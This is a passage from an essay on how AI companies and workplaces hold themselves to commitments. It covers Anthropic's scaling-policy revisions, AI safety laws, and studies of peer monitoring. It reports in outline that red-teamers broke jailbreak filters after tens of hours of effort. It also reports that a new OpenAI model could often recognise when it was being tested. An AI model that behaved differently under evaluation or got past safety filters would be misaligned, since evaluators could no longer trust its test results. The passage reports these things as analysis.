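He thinks this succeeded with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic's researchers built filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks. Engineers also had to fit the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies selling access to Claude used the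 same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and some doubted that the danger was real.

According to Karnofsky, the policy made the goal *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knew the leadership had publicly declared it and knew that everyone else knew. Anyone whose decision endangered the goal could therefore expect objections, and perhaps a complaint to senior managers. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, some teams would have made preventing jailbreaks a priority and others wouldn't, and one careless team could have undone the work of the rest.

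Preparing a public report on how it met the ASL-3 standard also helped Anthropic. Gathering the material showed staff where the defences were weakest. When someone later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This matches Harkin and colleagues' finding that people make more progress when they record it and report it to someone.

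The result is less impressive if jailbreaks remain easy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky published the essay, commented that about ten hours of effort would still break basically any model. Other readers pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which these protections did not cover. A researcher involved in that test added that the team later got past the biological filters too, after roughly 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic then fixed the flaw. The filters seem to have made misuse harder without preventing it. Karnofsky is unsure whether the work deserved all the effort it got.

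### Security work that the promise may have displaced

Karnofsky calls the policy's effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff and focus on protecting model weights. Much of the effort went into *egress bandwidth controls*, which limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so that stealing such a large file would take a long time. Karnofsky considers the controls a good bet but worries that they drew effort away from what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks.

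Access reviews and patching are safety work that no one outside the company rewards. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one task leads people to neglect tasks that earn no bonus. Avoiding public embarrassment over the ASL-3 standard acts as the bonus here, so the model predicts that a company will neglect work the standard doesn't cover. A promise can therefore make a company do unrewarded safety work only if it covers that work, and a short public document can't list every small fix.

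Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what the company had promised. Some thought the ASL-3 standard required it to stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the model weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard required less, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without the new controls.

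### When a company judges itself

The next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, were much harder to meet. Staff generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the corresponding thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without a pause that might last years, or equally burdensome restrictions. He cites the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that its highest level of security for model weights was not yet possible.

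Anthropic had made a promise it couldn't keep, which gave it a reason to avoid finding that the promise applied. Declaring that a model had the abilities that triggered the promise could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked those abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

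A larger deposit made the engineer in the earlier example more likely to do the review because a colleague was the referee. But when a company is its own referee, a heavier consequence can make it less honest. Suppose a company would lose 20 units by wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If it declares the model dangerous, it prevents that loss but commits itself to a response that loses it K units. If the model has probability p of being dangerous, declaring it dangerous benefits the company only when 20p is greater than K, so p has to be above K/20.

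| What a declaration of danger would require | Cost to the company (K) | Chance of danger above which declaring it pays |
|---|---|---|
| A public report | 1 | 5% |
| Extra safeguards | 4 | 20% |
| A pause of several months | 15 | 75% |
| A pause of several years | 30 | never |

The 20 units include only the company's own loss. If the company also counted the harm to everyone else, it would accept a pause at a much lower chance of danger.

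The evidence is rarely clear enough to overcome this incentive. More than nine months after activating the ASL-3 safeguards, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but couldn't show that it was low. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects it to last a long time. He argues that a company that paused during this period would look alarmist and its rivals would carry on.

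He concludes that a forcing function works best with a goal that is ambitious but achievable, and that will still be worth reaching if circumstances change. He suggests that a runner finishes a five-kilometre race faster when trying for a personal record than when trying for a world record. Epton and colleagues' review of goal-setting trials also favoured difficult but achievable goals. But a company that sets only achievable goals is no longer asking what would make its models safe, a question the old policy had at least tried to answer.

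### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, kept the existing ASL-3 protections but dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic moved its most demanding standards, including protection against theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following them alone. It promised to delay its own work only in certain situations that depend on what competitors are doing.

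In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment and related work. It says these are "not hard commitments", but promises to report whether it has met them and to try not to weaken a goal just because it has missed it. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report that assesses how dangerous its models are and explains why it is continuing. The reports cover some models that only its own staff use.

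The roadmap suits dull security work better than the old policy did, because its goals can include any work that staff think is worthwhile and feasible. Karnofsky thinks a missed goal will still bring embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. He admits that these consequences are a weaker threat than a halt to training, and that he can't be sure they will be enough.

The Risk Reports address the problem in the table by making it easier for Anthropic to be honest, since it can now describe a risk as high without having to stop work. Anthropic could also have let outsiders judge the risk, but version 3.0 required an outside review only when a report both covered an extremely capable model and left out important information. Karnofsky explains that a reviewer would see highly sensitive material and could damage the company with an unfair verdict. Independent reviewers are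 also hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might donate to them. Anthropic was already voluntarily arranging a review of its first report.

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Much of it still depends on interpretation, including its threshold for automated research. Anthropic will treat that threshold as crossed if AI can replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Version 3.4 specified that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

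A few months later METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. This doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which compares overall progress with a period before AI contributed much to research. But the figures are close enough that the choice of baseline matters. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about its risk assessments.

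### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Habryka thinks it did. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus, and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. He compared the change to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then uses a clause deep in its privacy policy to rewrite the promise and share the messages.

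Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier statements Habryka quoted, replied that he had been explaining what the policy required at the time and had not claimed it would never change. Karnofsky replied that his own writing on such policies had always discussed escape clauses and had presented regulation as the way these policies would reduce risk. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent and directed the complaint at other employees. In the essay, Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

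Habryka had also told Anthropic's staff for years that they couldn't protect the model weights from states and would change the standard when the time came to meet it. Habryka says they dismissed this, and people outside the company then planned on the assumption that such protection was feasible. A company that abandons a public commitment can mislead outsiders who relied on it, even if the change is wise, whereas engineers who abandon private commitments mostly disappoint themselves.

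Habryka argues more broadly that policies of this kind took up much of the talent in AI safety, people who could instead have been persuading governments to slow AI down directly. Karnofsky answered that he had seen almost no political appetite for that, whereas testing models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards had changed what companies did. Neither can show what the same people would have achieved if they had worked on something else.

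Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They also noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports.

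These exchanges show a weakness in Karnofsky's case for the roadmap. He says the policy had force mostly because staff knew that a goal was publicly declared and supported by the leadership, and he relies partly on embarrassment over missed goals to make the roadmap work. Yet he asks people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. If they agree, a company can lower a goal with less fear of embarrassment. He does want revisions to meet some resistance, and this one took about a year of effort. But outsiders often won't be able to tell whether Anthropic lowered a goal because it had learned something or because it had fallen behind.

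### Promises at other companies

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. A company can keep such a promise whatever its rivals do and without judging how dangerous a model is. OpenAI made such a promise in July 2023. It pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

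Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it anything close to the promised 20 per cent. The pledge set no yearly amount, so OpenAI could fall behind for a long time without clearly breaking it, and no outsider had the right to see the figures. After the two left, nobody at OpenAI had the same personal stake in the pledge. Such a promise would be harder to abandon if it set a quarterly amount and required an auditor.

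In 2025, OpenAI also revised its safety framework to let itself relax its safeguard requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). The change resembles the escape clause that Anthropic had widened in October 2024, and competition may have pushed both companies to loosen their commitments.

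A company that has weakened its promises may still pause. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It used the time for security work and safety tests. The testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, partly because it could often recognise a test, and OpenAI released it anyway.

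### Boards and trustees

A company can make its promises harder to change by requiring someone other than its executives to agree. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board of directors must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The board can therefore block a change, but the policy entitles the trustees only to give their views. The board approved version 3.0, so this check did not preserve the promise to pause.

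The trustees have more say over Risk Reports. Since April 2026 they have been able to demand an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. If Anthropic justifies continuing largely by arguing that other companies' models are already dangerous, both the board and the trustees must approve the report. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. These rules involve people who have less to gain from a favourable finding, though Anthropic could amend these rules too.

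Formal power is also of little use to a board whose members would lose their seats for using it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, so its board now also has to consider public shareholders, who will notice a delayed product much sooner than a weakened safeguard.

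### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

Karnofsky's hope that voluntary policies would feed into law has partly come true. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

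These laws turn a soft commitment into a hard one and give it an outside referee. But a $1 million fine is a small stake for Anthropic, which raised more than $80 billion by selling shares. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

The company also controls what its framework says. Under SB 53 it can amend the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also write a modest framework in the first place, much as most savers in John's trial chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, saying it wanted to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the risks it considers most serious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that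 companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A company might even weaken a framework because the law enforces it, since a state could sue over every ambitious promise in it.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with a high risk of misuse in hacking. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The Midas Project couldn't sue OpenAI itself, because only California's attorney general can sue for the fines.

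Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a risk report in a way an unwilling company couldn't evade, but still values the reports companies have published, which often contain embarrassing or alarming details. Legal duties of this kind are therefore most useful for catching a company that contradicts its own clear statements, and much less useful when its statements were vague from the start.

### The delay of November 2026

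On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had already put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

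Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Comparing the delay with those gaps shows how far it might set Anthropic back against its competitors. The benefit of the delay depends on how much the company improves security and alignment in the meantime.

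Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claim that it has paused pretraining. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause.

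The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect its weights against theft. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could reduce the company's revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law may therefore do more to keep some safety claims truthful than the laws written for AI, although it punishes misleading investors and doesn't require a company to be safe.

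Investors didn't obviously object to the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, but this doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy. Announcing a pause gets a chief executive headlines, and the pause can protect six weeks for engineers to do work that nobody outside will see, such as closing old accounts and fixing small flaws.

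The 14-day wait is easier to enforce than the old promise to pause, because it starts when training ends, without anyone first having to declare the model dangerous. It is also short enough for Anthropic to keep. The main uncertainty is the exemption for safety work, since Anthropic decides which research counts. The larger promise remains only in general terms. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, and Mowshowitz objects that Amodei hasn't explained how he would find that out.

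Anthropic has already let METR's researchers examine its internal data. It could make its next delay easier to verify by also giving METR the planned start date for training and a list of the security work to finish first. METR could then report whether training had begun before that work was finished.

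## Does being watched by colleagues change what people do, and does it last?

Colleagues often know things that a manager doesn't. The engineer at the next desk can tell whether an access review took an afternoon or five minutes, and may know which of the open accounts belong to people who have changed jobs. The manager sees only a form marking the review complete. Peer monitoring uses this knowledge and, unlike a progress report, doesn't rely on people describing their own work honestly. Rival firms can watch each other too, though they see far less of one another's daily work.

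### Disapproval in place of pay

Many firms share profits with their staff in the hope that everyone will work harder. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, point out that free riding should defeat this in a firm of any size. If ten people share the gain equally, each bears the whole burden of an extra hour's work and keeps a tenth of what it produces. Kandel and Lazear therefore add colleagues' disapproval to the calculation. In a simple version of their model, each worker chooses the effort, eᵢ, that maximises

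f(e)/N − C(eᵢ) − P(eᵢ)

Here f(e) is what the whole team produces, N is the number of people who share it, and C is the burden of the worker's own effort. P is the discomfort of colleagues' disapproval, which shrinks as the worker does more. Without P, a worker in a team of ten stops when the burden of another hour exceeds a tenth of the value that hour produces. The team would do best if everyone kept working until the burden exceeded the full value, so disapproval has to make up the other nine tenths.

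A task that people either do or skip needs less disapproval than that. Leaving present bias aside, suppose an access review takes 6 units of effort and brings the team 10 units of benefit. An engineer in a team of ten gets 1 of those 10 units, so doing the review leaves them 5 units worse off. The disapproval for skipping it therefore has to exceed 5 units.

| People sharing the benefit | The engineer's own share | Disapproval needed |
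|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 5 | more than 1 |
| 5 | 2 | more than 4 |
| 10 | 1 | more than 5 |
| 50 | 0.2 | more than 5.8 |

These figures assume that colleagues always notice. If they notice only one skipped review in four, their disapproval has to be worth more than 20 each time they notice. Kandel and Lazear distinguish *shame*, which requires an observer, from *guilt*, which people feel even when nobody knows what they did. Guilt could keep people doing access reviews that no one sees, but a company can't easily create guilt. Shame depends on arrangements that a company can change, such as who sits near whom and who reads which records. It also helps if observers understand the work, which may be one reason partnerships are so common among people in similar occupations.

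Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti used a virtual workplace to test whether being watched by colleagues changes what people do. Free riding was widespread when participants shared the team's earnings, but peer pressure could overcome it. The monitoring was very weak, since participants were anonymous and could not meet or threaten each other.

Peer pressure is uncomfortable. A team can produce more when colleagues watch each other and still be less happy, particularly if some members can't reach the standard however hard they try.

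### Who will do the complaining?

The formula assumes that somebody will express disapproval. Suppose a colleague in the team of ten notices that the engineer has skipped a review. Raising the matter gets the review done but causes the colleague 2 units of awkwardness. The team gains 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 units overall, but the colleague gains 1 and loses 2, so it is easier to say nothing and hope that someone else speaks up. This is the *second-order free-rider problem*. The team could also punish those who keep quiet, but somebody would have to make the effort to do that too.

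The problem is smaller when people work together for a long time. If one complaint keeps the engineer careful for the next three reviews, the colleague loses 2 units but gains 3.

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that many people will punish free riders even at a loss to themselves. They put participants in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group gained 1.6 tokens but the giver lost money. Without punishment, contributions fell as the rounds went on. In other rounds, players could see what everyone had given and pay to reduce another player's income. They punished low contributors heavily, and more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. Contributions rose, and came close to the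 maximum in groups that stayed together. Players punished even when the groups changed every round and they were unlikely to benefit if the punished player gave more later.

Economists call this willingness *strong reciprocity*. Carpenter argues that it can explain why team members monitor each other, even if the team is large or its members receive different information about who is shirking.

But the punished players in that experiment couldn't retaliate. Nikiforakis ran a version in which they could, and contributions fell steadily towards zero, at about the same rate as with no punishment, whether or not the groups stayed together. People who expected retaliation were less willing to punish. An engineer who reports a colleague's skipped review may likewise find that colleague slow to approve the engineer's own work next month.

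Groups can also punish the wrong people. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game in 16 cities. Players in some cities punished almost nobody except free riders, but in others they punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some of those cities the chance to punish did not increase cooperation. This *antisocial punishment* was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Some of it may have been revenge, since high contributors tend to do much of the punishing.

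Peer pressure therefore enforces whatever a group already values. In a team that values speed, colleagues may disapprove of the engineer whose thorough reviews hold everyone up. The experiments also used fines, which office colleagues can rarely impose, although later studies found that expressing disapproval can sustain cooperation too.

### Cashiers who could see each other

Supermarket cashiers can free ride in the way Kandel and Lazear describe. Their pay barely depends on speed, and when one cashier works slowly, the others have more customers to serve because customers join the shortest queue. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2006) used two years of scanner records from an American supermarket chain to measure how many items each cashier scanned per second. The sample was 394 cashiers in six stores, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2009).

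Mas and Moretti compared changes in a cashier's speed over ten minutes with changes in who else was on duty. The chain did not assign shifts at random, but it set schedules two weeks ahead and gave workers much of the choice, and fast cashiers were no more likely than slow ones to arrive just before a rush. The timing of arrivals and departures was therefore close to random.

When a faster-than-average cashier replaced a slower one, the others on the shift sped up by about 1.1 per cent. If co-workers were usually 10 per cent faster, a cashier worked 1.7 per cent faster. For someone who scans 30 items a minute, that is an extra half an item a minute.

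The layout of the tills helps to explain why, because each cashier faces some colleagues and has others behind. Cashiers responded to the fast colleagues who could see them, and the effect was stronger at nearby tills. If fast colleagues simply inspired people, cashiers would have responded to the ones they could see. The arrival of any extra cashier, fast or slow, made people within the newcomer's view work faster and people outside it work slower. The second group seems to have let the newcomer do more of the work. Mas and Moretti (2009), the published version of the study, also attributes the effect to social pressure.

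Cashiers also responded more to colleagues whose shifts often overlapped with theirs. The slowest cashiers improved most, and the fast ones did not slow down when they worked with slow colleagues.

The effect is impressive, though small, because nobody had asked these cashiers to monitor each other or given them any power to punish. But a cashier's work is unusually easy to observe. Anyone facing the till can see a queue growing, whereas it is hard to tell by watching an engineer whether they are reviewing an access list or doing something else. The ten-minute comparisons also can't show whether anyone kept up a faster pace after the observer had gone home.

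### Savers with a monitor in the village

In *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment*, Breza and Chandrasekhar (2019) helped about 1,300 people in 60 villages in Karnataka, India, set a six-month savings goal and open an account at a bank or post office. Every two weeks a surveyor visited each saver, checked the passbook and reminded them of their goal. Some savers also had a *monitor*, another villager to whom the surveyor then showed the latest balance. The monitor could not impose a fine or stop a withdrawal, so the arrangement was a soft commitment.

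In half of the villages, the researchers assigned monitors at random. Savers with a monitor ended up with 36 per cent more in total savings than those without. This total included other accounts and cash at home, so they had not simply moved money into the monitored account. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 76 per cent. Only about 14 per cent of savers with a monitor reached their goal, compared with about 7 per cent of those without one.

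The comparison group got the same fortnightly visits and reminders, so the 36 per cent increase came from adding a monitor. Breza and Chandrasekhar think the reason is reputation. Saving is a sign of responsibility in these villages, and 63 per cent of monitors told other people how their saver was doing. To test the idea, they mapped who visited, advised, lent to and prayed with whom in each village. A monitor one standard deviation better connected than average raised savings by about another 17 per cent. A monitor two links from the saver, such as a friend of a friend, raised savings by about 20 per cent more than one three links away.

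Fifteen months after the monitoring ended, the researchers asked other villagers about the savers. The villagers were more likely to think well of savers who had reached their goals, and poorly of those who had not, if the saver's monitor was well connected. News of the savers' results seems to have spread, although the researchers don't claim that reputation was the only influence.

Monitors earned 50 rupees (about $1) if their saver got halfway to the goal and another 150 if the saver reached it, so some may have nagged their saver to earn the money. If they had, monitored savers should have clustered just above the halfway mark, but they were less likely than other savers to do so. The trial also involved willing people, since anyone who disliked the idea of a neighbour knowing their balance could stay away from the meeting at which the researchers assigned monitors. Only 57 per cent of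 potential savers came.

In the other 30 villages, savers took turns choosing their own monitor. People with a monitor there saved no more than people without one. But those without one saved far more than their counterparts in the first 30 villages, and roughly as much as savers with a monitor. Breza and Chandrasekhar suggest that the benefit of monitoring spread to people without monitors, perhaps because they overheard more conversations about saving. Alternatively, a monitor chosen by the saver may add little, and something else about these villages may have raised everyone's savings.

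### Do people need the peer, or only the feedback?

Kast, Meier and Pomeranz (2018), in *Saving more in groups*, tried to separate the two in Chile. They worked with 2,687 small traders who already met regularly in groups to repay loans, and offered everyone a savings account. In half of the groups, members could also announce a weekly savings goal. At later meetings the group checked their deposit slips, and those who had met their goal received a sticker and eventually a diploma.

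Over a year, people in these groups made 3.7 times as many deposits as people with the basic account, and their average balance was almost twice as high. Raising the interest rate from 0.3 to 5 per cent had no effect on most people. But the average number of deposits rose from a very low base, from about 0.3 per person a year to 1.1, and more than half of the group members who opened an account never added to the opening deposit.

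A year later, the researchers tested text messages on 871 of the account holders. One group received a weekly message about whether they had made their deposit, and a "Savings Buddy" of their choice was told the same thing. A second group received the message about their own deposit, along with the share of similar savers who had made one. A third group received no messages. All three groups had set weekly goals.

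The messages nearly tripled the number of deposits, from 0.14 to 0.41 per person over three months. Having a buddy made no detectable difference. Messages with a buddy added 0.24 deposits and messages without one added 0.30, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The messages told people what share of other savers had made a deposit that week, but this probably wasn't a strong substitute for a buddy, because the share averaged only 6 per cent. Kast and colleagues estimate that text messages had at least three quarters of the effect of the group meetings, though they warn that the two experiments covered different people and periods.

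Peer pressure was therefore not necessary here. The experiment can't show which element was necessary, because every message also served as a reminder. It was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the buddy, particularly as only about 41 per cent of people offered that service signed up.

A monitor raised savings by a third in India, but a buddy had no visible effect in Chile, even though both trials compared them with people who got regular feedback. The choice of observer may explain the difference. Breza and Chandrasekhar drew their monitors at random from people in the village. The Chilean savers picked their own, and three quarters of them picked a child, a partner or a close friend. A saver's daughter already has a settled opinion of her mother and little reason to discuss her mother's deposits with the neighbours. Neither trial tested this explanation, and the Indian finding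 that socially closer monitors worked better counts somewhat against it.

Kast and colleagues also doubt whether the extra saving was good for participants, who were borrowing at 90 per cent a year and could have repaid debt instead. A small emergency reserve may have been worth what it cost them, about 70 cents in interest over three months. But a group that checks deposit slips will push its members towards the goal they announced, whether or not that goal was wise.

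### What happens when the checking stops

The Chilean savers went back to their old behaviour once the messages ended. Researchers have studied the same question in hospitals, with a routine that protects other people.

Hand washing between patients prevents infections, but staff do it less than half the time. One reason is the time it takes, since a nurse may need to wash up to 100 times in a 12-hour shift. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* describes a study of more than 4,000 caregivers in which the hand-washing rate fell from 43 per cent at the start of a 12-hour shift to 35 per cent at the end.

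The same researchers then studied electronic monitoring in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015). They used data from 71 units in 42 hospitals, where more than 5,200 caregivers wore badges that recorded each use of a soap or sanitiser dispenser. The units switched the system on at different times over three years, which let the researchers separate its effect from any general trend in hand washing. Caregivers were monitored by an electronic system whose records could reach managers, rather than by a colleague, so the study is evidence about being watched in general and only indirectly about peers.

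Hand washing rose from 28.4 dispenser uses per bed a day in the weeks before the launch to 46 at the launch, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Use kept rising for 20 months and then slowly declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month, still far above the level before the launch. At the same rate of decline, the whole gain would have taken about ten years to disappear.

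Nine units stopped using badges to track individuals, although their dispensers still counted each use. Hand washing in those units fell below its pre-monitoring level. After as much as three years of practice, the staff had not formed a habit that lasted without the badges.

Staats and colleagues suggest that the cause was *crowding out*, in which people lose their own motive for doing something once others control it or pay them for it. On this account, a nurse who used to wash for the patients' sake gradually comes to wash because the badge records it, and has neither reason once the badge is gone. This explanation is a conjecture. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, says in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that they lacked the data to study the psychology behind the fall.

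Other explanations fit the same figures. Staff may have taken the end of tracking as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand washing. The nine units were also not chosen at random, and a hospital that drops a monitoring system may be cutting training or staff at the same time. A hospital could test these explanations by withdrawing the badges from randomly chosen units and telling staff in some of them that the standard still applied. If the fall in hand washing came from staff losing their own motivation, the announcement should make little difference.

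Staats and colleagues also found that units with better hand washing before monitoring began gained more from it. They interpret this as a sign that monitoring works best alongside strong social norms, which suggests that colleagues mattered even in an electronic system. Monitoring may also work without naming individuals. In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of an Electronic Hand Hygiene Reminder System*, Ellison, Barysauskas and colleagues (2015) found that showing staff in two intensive care units their whole unit's performance in real time could increase hand washing.

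The results from the Indian villages seem to contradict those from the hospitals. Fifteen months after the monitors stopped receiving news, savers who had been randomly assigned a monitor still had about as large an advantage as at the end of the trial. That estimate is noisy, and chance alone could produce one that large about 12 per cent of the time.

| | Who saw the record | While it lasted | After it stopped |
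|---|---|---|---|
| Savings in India (Breza and Chandrasekhar) | A fellow villager | 36% more savings | A similar but uncertain gain 15 months later |
| Text messages in Chile (Kast and colleagues) | The saver, and sometimes a chosen buddy | Nearly three times as many deposits | No difference from the control group |
| Hand washing (Staats and colleagues) | The hospital's tracking system | A large rise, then a slow decline | Below the starting level |

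The difference may have more to do with what the researchers measured than with who was watching. Savings accumulate, so someone who puts away 100 rupees a fortnight for six months and then stops still has 1,300 rupees a year later if they don't spend it. Hands have to be cleaned again for each patient. The Chilean savings groups show both patterns, because members' deposits became much less frequent during the year while their balances held steady. The Indian result therefore shows that people kept the money, but not that they kept up the habit of saving.

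Reputation could still have made the Indian gains last longer. The neighbours' opinions remained after the monitoring ended, so a saver who had become known as responsible had a reputation to protect. The savers had also volunteered and chosen their own goals, while the caregivers' employers had introduced the badges.

An access review is closer to hand washing, because more accounts go out of date every week. This evidence suggests that a company that starts checking recurring work like this should expect to keep checking it, and that if it stops, it might do worse than if it had never started.

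### Surgical checklists in use and on paper

Hospitals have also tried to build peer monitoring into a routine. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist makes the team stop three times: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Someone reads out each item, such as the patient's identity, the place to cut and whether the patient has had antibiotics, and the others answer aloud. Everyone in the room can hear if a step has been missed, and a nurse has an accepted moment to correct a surgeon. This makes complaining less of a burden on the person who does it, and that burden is what causes the second-order free-rider problem.

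Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, compared results before and after eight hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. Deaths fell by almost half. The study had no control group, so other improvements could have contributed, and staff may have been more careful because researchers were collecting data.

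Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 of these hospitals and detected no significant improvement.

| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
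|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations studied | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The checklist may still have helped in Ontario. The figures there are compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with anything close to the halving that the earlier study found. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

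In an editorial published with the study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation for the result was that staff had not really used the checklist. The very high rates of use in Ontario came from the hospitals' own reports. A nurse can tick every box without anyone pausing to listen, and requiring hospitals to publish their rate of use gives them an incentive to get the boxes ticked, even if staff skip the checks. Leape also thought that three months was too short for teams to learn a new way of working together.

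The opposing view is that Ontario shows what a checklist achieves when a government orders it, and that the eight hospitals had unusual enthusiasm and support. Both views accept that teams can adopt the checklist without having the conversation it is meant to start. They differ over whether the checklist saves lives when a team uses it properly. Observers in a random sample of Ontario's operating theatres could have helped to settle that, but Urbach and colleagues had to rely on the hospitals' own reports.

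## Can engineers inside an AI company hold one another to safety practices?

Software engineers have a check similar to the surgical team's pause. At most large software companies, an engineer can't add code to a product until a colleague has read and approved it. Asking for a correction takes little courage, because the company has made it part of the colleague's job. Some of the other ways engineers check one another demand far more of the person who objects.

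### Where engineers check one another

| Routine | What a colleague can see | What they can do | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
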